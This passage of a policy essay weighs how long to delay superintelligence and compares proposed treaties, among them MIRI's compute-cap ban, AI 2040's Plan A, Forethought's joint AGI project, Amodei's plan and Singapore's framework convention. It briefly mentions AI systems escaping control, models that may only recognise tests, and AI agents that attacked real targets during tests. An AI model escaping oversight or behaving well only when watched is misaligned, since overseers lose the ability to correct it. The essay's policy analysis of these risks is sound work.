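A smaller gain in life expectancy would change the best delay more. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be 9.2 years. If it did nothing for life expectancy, a model that counts only life-years would give no reason to launch. One reader pointed out that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only a tenth of people received them, the average gain would still be large and the best delay would be 5.8 years, but the other nine-tenths would have faced the risk without benefiting.

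A more serious problem is that the model overstates the death rate in the first years of a delay about threefold. Bostrom assumes that a person with 40 years left is equally likely to die in any year, which gives a rate of 2.5% a year. In reality, most of those deaths come late in life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of 8.2 billion. With the real rate, which would rise as the people now alive grew older, the best delay in the main example is between eight and ten years.

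At the real death rate, a year's delay leads to at most 62 million deaths, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million existing people on average. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about three quarters of a point, even if future generations are given no weight. In the example with a starting risk of 30% and r at 0.05, where Bostrom's death rate made an immediate launch best, waiting lowers the risk by 1.5 points a year, about twice the reduction needed.

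The average also hides a conflict between age groups. Someone in their late eighties may have a 10% chance of dying each year, so their best delay in the main example is less than three months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting for many years. Bostrom points out that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old, the sick and the poor, would favour an earlier launch. But the young would lose the most from a failed launch because they have the most ordinary life ahead of them.

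### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent to building superintelligence. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds it. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand.

Jan Kulveit made a related criticism on the forum, arguing that the calculation leaves out most of what people want, such as for their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still needs to know the odds, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

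This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet the demand for consent. Someone who would gain from a gamble on average may still refuse it, and a company has no obvious right to accept it for them. The Future of Life Institute's US poll suggests that majority consent would be hard to get now. A treaty would at least leave the decision to governments, some of which are accountable to voters.

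### A delay that achieves nothing, or never ends

In these models, risk falls automatically as time passes, but in reality it falls only if people use the time for safety research. When r is zero, a delay of any length leaves the risk unchanged, so the best choice is either no delay or a permanent one. A treaty could accidentally lower r, for example by closing the laboratories where safety researchers work or denying them the computing power they need. In the main example, a drop in r from 0.25 to 0.05 would turn a five-year delay from a gain of 154 years of life expectancy into a loss of 28 years.

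A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom considers this more likely under a tightly enforced international agreement than under a pause by one company, because development could not continue elsewhere and no competitor would force the pause to end. Each time the ban was due to expire, officials might extend it a little longer. If those in power were always fairly young and healthy, they would never be in much of a hurry to end it.

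In the main example, a five-year delay raises the life expectancy of people alive today from 980 to 1,134 years, but a permanent ban lowers it to 40. The delay therefore lowers life expectancy overall if it has more than about a 14% chance of becoming permanent. An expiry date that takes effect unless the parties renew the treaty would reduce that chance, though it could also end the delay before AI was safe. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspect each other's biggest data centres.

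This reasoning easily justifies the extra year or two that Amodei wants. With a starting risk of 30%, that delay benefits people now alive if safety research reduces the risk by about 6% a year, even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. A ban lasting decades is justified only by a much higher starting risk or concern for future generations. Scher and colleagues say even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. With a starting risk of 10% and an r of 0.25, the best delay is six months for people alive today and 13 years for the survival of humanity.

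## What binding international rules have been proposed?

The strictest proposal for binding rules would ban the training of new AI models on the scale of today's best, possibly for decades. The mildest would commit governments to common aims and leave any limits for later. The three in between are a slowdown of about ten years, a single international project to build human-level AI, and a plan for national laws alongside talks with China. Only the ban and the international project have draft treaty articles. The other three are set out in a scenario, a pair of essays and a speech, so many of their details are undecided.

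### A ban led by the United States and China

The most complete text is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It appeared in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026. Its central idea is a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted a treaty around such a cap in 2023.

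Each party to the MIRI draft would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before a system exists, so unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits are numbers of operations:

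| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developer must report it, use only approved techniques and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* gives an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4. Under the limits, companies could keep running those models but not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose low numbers because they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low, and because algorithms will probably improve before any agreement takes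 effect.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing. Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could break the reporting rule by performing 10^22 operations in about a week, but it would need two years to perform the 10^24 operations that would break the ban.

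### Restrictions on research

A cap on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one at the limit of the ban today. The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

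Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". One of their precedents is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, so the question is still unsettled. AI research would be harder to contain than early nuclear research because the knowledge is already spread across companies and universities. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials might interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and keep track of where they were employed.

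Current AI services could continue under the draft. It also encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and allows exceptions to the training limits for uses such as self-driving cars. These provisions would preserve much of AI's current benefit, but permitted research would be hard to separate from restricted research. A more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model might also work for a general one, and officials would have to decide whether the researcher could publish it.

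### Who would enforce the ban?

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the technical body that manages the limits day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The Council could amend the agreement as soon as its own members agreed, so most states could not block updates to outdated rules. However, countries outside the Council would have to accept changes they had no vote on.

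An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave those countries more say. Published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it has the same training limits but a central agency. Every state has one vote in the agency's general conference, and a 15-member council makes most decisions by majority vote. This is fairer to smaller states, but the United States and China would be much less likely to accept a body that could outvote them both.

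The need for consensus also makes enforcement harder. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto a ruling against itself, or even a short-notice inspection of one of its own sites. The draft lets each gather its own intelligence, but if one caught the other cheating, the Council probably couldn't act on it.

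In that case, the draft lets a party act alone if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence. It may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force must be proportionate and stop once the danger has passed, and the attacker must publicly state its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, although an attacker with a seat could presumably veto any criticism.

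These provisions apply even to countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They also cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not ordinarily considered one. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. A country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, and the danger would be greatest if it had nuclear weapons.

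Scher and colleagues reply that countries may use force against a dangerous AI project whatever a treaty says, and that stating the conditions for using force makes abuse less likely. This is a reasonable argument for including the article, but the ban still relies heavily on governments believing that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that doubted this would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre.

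### When would the ban end?

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They would also want any further development to happen in a project that the whole world could monitor.

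The proposal sets no threshold for meeting these conditions. Permanently relaxing the limits would also require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but before leaving it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could still attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

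They also describe their numbers as guesses and their definition of AI as possibly too broad, and they leave many technical details to unwritten annexes. They think a ban adopted soon would probably work, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and hidden government projects could defeat it. They accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger, but want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment proves very hard.

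MIRI also says there is currently no political will for the ban, so it suggests starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year story, but a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the main example from Bostrom's model, a ten-year delay is too long for the people now alive but too short for humanity's survival.

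The two governments first declare their computing power and halt new training, for about six months in 2029 according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*. Companies then resume work in data centres that both governments can inspect, under a ceiling on AI's capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of the greatest human geniuses. These systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres until people trust AI enough to develop it further.

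Plan A and the MIRI draft take opposite approaches to publishing AI research. Under the MIRI draft, publishing a better training algorithm could be a violation. Under Plan A, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders study their models, though they would keep the weights secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework". Publication would help people notice a dangerous method before anyone used it widely, but it would also give the method to any hidden project. The AI Futures Project hopes that control of chips would keep such projects small.

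Plan A says much less about how governments would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, the parties ban whatever a majority of nations considers unsafe, with each nation "weighted by bargaining clout".

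The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is half an agreement, because treaties are supposed to replace such trials of strength with a procedure. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but thought even the loose version was much better than no deal. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team adds that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate their bans without creating a central world authority. That may make the deal easier to sign, but the first serious dispute would test the whole agreement.

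The penalty for breaking the deal is the loss of both countries' computing power. *AI 2040 Plan A* calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scheme, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

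The critic doubts that this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them when AI was becoming dangerous. A country might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, for example because its rival's economy depended on them more than its own did.

If the chips survived a collapse, the result could be worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A builds up a huge stock of computing power, which countries could suddenly turn to AI research. Someone who already thinks catastrophe is almost certain has little to lose from this, but someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a chip shortage would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion, would be accepting a much greater danger.

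Privacy is another objection. Plan A would ban the release of weights for advanced models and give governments physical access to most AI activity, so they could read much of what people asked AI to do. The author who replied said Plan A would still work well enough if it allowed far more private use and dropped the ban on open weights.

The AI Futures Project also considers a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks it might be better than Plan A. Its main worry is that a halt would collapse within a decade or so and the race would restart. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about thirty years. Supporters of a halt therefore need to believe that it would hold for a very long time, or that a few years without progress would be valuable even if it did not. Plan A depends instead on somewhat more capable AI being safe to build and helping with alignment.

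Plan A has no fixed end date either. Governments would raise the ceiling as they became confident in each generation of AI. They would hand some powers to AI, such as the final say on nuclear weapons, once they were very certain it was aligned. Astral Codex Ten's guess for this handover is around 2040. Superintelligence would come only afterwards, and could be delayed until 2100 if the AI systems said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

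### One international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of skill. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a worldwide network of communications satellites.

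The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. China could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. Forethought accepts that such a small group is unjust to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would agree to a more representative one.

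Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training their own frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought a share would not get a vote. The United States could win most votes alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

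Other provisions guard against an American takeover. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could use them. Countries in good standing would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the profits. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

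Forethought wants the project to do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring human-level AI sooner. In return, the project would be far enough ahead to stop for months at a critical moment without losing its lead. This depends on keeping rivals well behind. If China refused to join and carried on alone, the members might end up in the race they had hoped to avoid.

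A joint project also needs a safe way to build human-level AI. Scher and colleagues reject the idea because nobody, including an international team, knows how to align such a system. Someone who thought alignment was easy might still prefer a joint project, since one of its main purposes is to prevent a single country from controlling superintelligence. The founding treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

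### National laws and coordination with China

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Second, democratic governments and industry set the pace of development together. Third, the United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

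The same essay outlines a law based on five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must have the models tested and audited.
- Evaluators must work inside the companies.
- Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The frontier as a whole must advance at a controlled pace.

The industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed would be one such speed limit.

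These principles are for national legislation, so they would not create any duty under international law. US regulators and courts could enforce an American law against companies working in the United States, but a Chinese company could ignore it unless China passed a similar law or signed an agreement. The plan therefore needs its third step to slow development for long, and for that step Amodei offers a direction for diplomacy but no treaty terms.

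Amodei rejects a general halt because he thinks it would be impossible to arrange, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This explains why he wants to keep the export controls, although asking China to cooperate while denying it chips will not make negotiations easier.

The first three principles, which cover risk assessments, audits and evaluators, would be useful even if nobody slowed AI development, because they help outsiders find out whether control methods work. A government could adopt them quickly and postpone the debate about pace until it had better evidence.

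### A framework convention

Singapore's proposal would initially require the least of governments. On 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The convention was an idea for discussion with no draft text, so it did not specify penalties or an end date.

Garekar compares it to the UN climate convention. Balakrishnan also suggested a new body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. He called for rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He wanted every state to have a say, including those without advanced models. Turkey's president,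 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework at the same meeting.

States could join a framework convention on AI without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or how fast it should develop. They would then have an institution ready if they later wanted stricter rules. But a state can join a framework and then refuse the limits that follow. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. If human-level AI arrived before the first protocol on AI, the convention might have done little to make it safer.

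### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on three points. If a design makes sense even with mature control methods, the case for it does not depend on those methods arriving too late. Specifying what evidence would end the limits makes an accidental permanent ban less likely. The last column matters because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it, while dangerous AI could be built anywhere.

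| Design | Does it need control methods to be immature to make sense? | Does it say what evidence would end the limits? | Does it bind states that have not signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Mostly. Its authors also hope to limit misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. | Partly. It suggests conditions but no measurable test. | Not legally, but outsiders lose access to AI chips and risk sanctions or attack. |
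| Plan A | Mostly. It is also meant to spread power more widely. | Partly. Limits rise with confidence in safety, but there is no fixed test. | No. It relies on US and Chinese control of the chip supply. |
| Forethought's project | No. It would also stop one country from controlling superintelligence. | No. It sets a deadline for permanent arrangements instead. | No, but states that keep training frontier models lose AI-related trade. |
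| Amodei's plan | For the limits on pace, yes. Audits and evaluators are useful anyway. | Partly. Evaluators would confirm that developers had made each model safe enough. | No. National laws bind companies within their reach. |
| Singapore's convention | No. Common standards and institutions would be useful anyway. | Not yet, because it contains no limits. | No. |

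## Should binding rules wait until the risks are better understood?

Waiting makes sense only if governments will probably learn how dangerous AI is while they still have time to act. Critics of early rules have a strong case against detailed limits that would be hard to change, but a weaker one against limits that governments can adjust or let lapse, and against requirements that produce evidence about the risks.

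Both sides start from a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments could easily steer a new technology, but they know too little about its harms to choose a direction. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and steering it is slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage that *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, gives the example of cars in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

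Critics of early AI rules stress how little is known about the risks, while supporters stress the difficulty of acting late. Collingridge did not conclude that governments should wait. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he offered several remedies that later writers have neglected. He wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid depending on a few very large units with specialised and costly infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its handful of companies and enormous data centres, is close to what he warned against.

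### Regulators may not know what to regulate

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its largest effects will take decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty. They expect drastic rules designed for superintelligence to make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

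AI is also hard to target with a rule. Parson includes it among technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so a rule written around the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Even Amodei, who now wants legislation, concedes that the right policies were hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best reply to the case for waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is essential, but point out that demands for more of it helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that governments lacking evidence should start with rules that produce it, and they list 15 goals for such rules. A duty to report serious incidents would qualify, since governments could adopt it without first deciding how dangerous AI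 is.

Some of the risks are also better understood now. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns that had been only theoretical until the past year now had empirical support. The attacks in July added a good deal more evidence. But a treaty drafter can't work out whether to limit training at 10^24 operations or 10^26 just from knowing that AI agents sometimes attack strangers. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger against numerical limits than against reporting or testing.

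### A treaty could lock in early mistakes

Parson also warns that lawmakers may define a rule's scope so rigidly that small technical advances get around it. Researchers easily avoided clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research in this way. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, adds that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace reached too far.

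Treaties make such errors harder to correct because an amendment normally needs every party's consent. A rule that isn't updated can also become too weak, as a fixed limit on training compute would if algorithms improved.

The reply is that doing nothing also makes later change harder. Parson notes that by the time a harm is clear, companies and customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Environmental law has often caught up anyway, but he counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. If an AI system permanently escaped control, legislators could not correct the mistake with later laws.

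Early restrictions do not have to become permanent either. Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, stopped in the 1970s while experts assessed whether it could cause a catastrophe. It then resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Parson acknowledges that nobody can be sure whether the assessment was sound or the researchers were lucky. The restriction was also easier to arrange than an AI treaty would be, because public agencies funded much of the work and the scientists were a small, close community. The episode still shows that people can stop risky research on thin evidence and resume it when they have learned more.

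### Strict rules could concentrate power

Someone has to enforce a strict rule, and critics distrust the likely candidates. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argues in a 2026 critique of Anthropic's call for a pause option that a working pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. It expects national security agencies to gain power at the expense of citizens and businesses. Its precedent is the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon, after which officials spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians. (The group also doubts that rival states would comply, which is a separate problem.)

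Kapoor and Narayanan share this fear in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and they expect each new one to prompt similar demands for intervention until governments have permanent authority over what people may build, publish and research. MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict research, is a good example of what they fear.

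The media scholar Dave Karpf is more worried about the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by making its rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators working in a company's offices would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one, and an evaluator paid the full salary would probably depend on funders who had invested in Anthropic.

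Amodei compares AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because governments require it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. This is a good argument against letting companies set the pace, and it supports binding rules. A treaty that obliged states to require monitoring and enforce it with heavy fines would meet his objection better than any company's promise.

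Drafters can also protect small companies by applying a rule only to training runs above a high size threshold. A company that could not afford to train a frontier model would then have nothing to report. A threshold does less to address the worry about surveillance, because inspectors have to monitor more computers as it falls. A rule covering only the few dozen largest data centres would extend state power modestly, while MIRI's draft, which covers any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, would extend it much further.

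### Resilience might protect people better

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI more seriously than critics of regulation often do. They call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take these human and organisational bottlenecks. Many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics fall in the same quadrant because both expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. The missing quadrant contains the few people who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

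Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the best investment is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They note that nobody made the internet safer by restricting access to computers. Companies paid people to report security flaws, tested software automatically and got better at installing fixes. Freely available programs have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Governments could protect against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Restrictions on a model, by contrast, would help only until someone else built an equally capable one, which Kapoor and Narayanan think takes a few months.

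The AI Futures Project replies, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that recursive self-improvement will probably begin within two to ten years and produce AI so capable that estimates of its limits will no longer matter. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are testing it. In their first experiments, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But an AI system can be dangerous without writing good papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it.

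Resilience also helps much more with misuse than with loss of control, because a hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack but humanity could not recover from extinction. And resilience depends on the same slow institutions that are supposed to make AI's effects gradual. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts so far underwhelming, and explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. If power companies need several years to secure their systems, slower AI development would help them finish in time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo does not become a goal in itself.

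The two approaches are therefore compatible, although they compete for money and political attention. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction either. They set a higher bar for measures that act before a harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal government. A treaty limiting AI development would do the first two, but it would not have to bypass normal government, because most democracies would debate it in their legislatures before ratifying it.

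### Keeping options open

Economists say that waiting has an option value when a step is hard to reverse and better information is coming. Critics of binding rules apply this argument to signing a treaty, while supporters apply it to building superintelligence. Bostrom's model covers how long to delay AI itself, not whether to delay the rules, but option value matters for both.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. In the model, the technology raises growth, but some industries cannot stop using it if a disaster happens. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure it is safe.

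They illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

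Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. If the damage is small, however, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner.

Learning is slow in this model because an uneventful year is weak evidence of safety. If μ is the current probability of a disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the odds μ ÷ (1 − μ) are multiplied by e^(−λt) after t uneventful years. With the figures above, ten uneventful years reduce the probability only from 20% to 13%.

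The model is about using a technology, while most draft treaties would limit training. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, such as that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, waiting teaches them less. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends something similar, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on how much a company may experiment. However, experiments with frontier AI may not stay small, since the models that attacked real targets in July were taking part in tests.

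*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn both by scaling a technology up, which it cannot undo, and by letting time pass, which postpones the benefits. In the model, the regulator does not know how much the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on the technology's scale that changes as new evidence comes in. The company is free to go more slowly than the cap allows, and if it does so to keep its options open, society also benefits.

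The cap is also the only policy giving this protection that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. That would be valuable in a treaty that has to survive several changes of government. But in the model, a single regulator can see how far the company has gone. Under a treaty, rival states would have to agree on the evidence each time they moved the cap.

### Acting or waiting, in numbers

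Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would cause a harm of 100. A rule in place in time would prevent all of that harm, but an unnecessary rule would cause a harm of 3. For simplicity, the example leaves out any harm caused by a rule that is needed.

Acting now has an expected loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If governments wait and learn the truth in time, they lose nothing, because they adopt the rule only if they need it. If they don't learn in time, their expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If L is the chance of learning in time, waiting has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − L), which is less than 2.7 only when L is above 73%.

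If the rule prevents only half the harm, acting costs 2.7 + 5 = 7.7 and waiting costs 10 − 5L. Waiting is then better when L is above 46%. In general, waiting is better when

L > 1 − ((1 − p) × c) ÷ (p × e × H),

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H the harm, c the cost of an unneeded rule and e the share of the harm that a rule prevents. The table changes one input at a time from the original example, except in the last row, where an early rule prevents half the harm and a better-informed later one prevents 90%.

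| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the chance of learning in time exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The rule prevents half the harm | 46% |
| The danger has a 2% chance of being real | 0% (waiting is always better) |
| An unneeded rule costs 10 | 10% |
| The danger has a 25% chance of being real | 91% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 97% |
| Waiting leads to a better rule | 26% |

Kapoor and Narayanan would probably use lower estimates for the probability of the danger and the share of harm a rule prevents. The Internet Governance Project would use a higher estimate for the damage an unneeded rule does, because it counts surveillance and lost freedom as well as lost business. Someone who worries most about bad drafting would choose the last row. Scher and colleagues would use a higher estimate for the harm, perhaps enormously higher, because it includes human extinction.

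Supporters would also question whether governments could understand the risks and get a rule into force before the danger arrived. An equal weighting of the three forecasts compared earlier gives human-level AI at least a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If learning and rule-making took until then, governments would have at most a 70% chance of being in time, even if they were certain to learn the truth. That is just below the 73% needed to justify waiting in the original example. On Ord's forecast, the chance could be as high as 83%, so waiting might be better.

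If a rule would be half effective and there is a 70% chance that governments have until the end of 2030, waiting is better when they have at least a two-in-three chance of learning the truth about the risks by then. That seems optimistic, because specialists cannot yet tell whether the newest models behave well or merely recognise tests. But the danger might come some years after human-level AI, which would leave more time to learn.

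### Rules that can change

The table assumes that governments choose a rule once and keep it. Its last row changes if they can adopt the imperfect rule now and revise it later. Suppose that if they learn the truth in time, they replace the early rule with the better one or repeal it, which reduces the loss from an unneeded rule from 3 to 1. Acting now then has an expected loss of 1.9 if they learn in time and 7.7 if they do not, compared with 1 and 10 for waiting. Waiting is now better only if the chance of learning in time exceeds 72%, up from 26%. A treaty that its parties can easily revise therefore removes most of the advantage of waiting for a better one.

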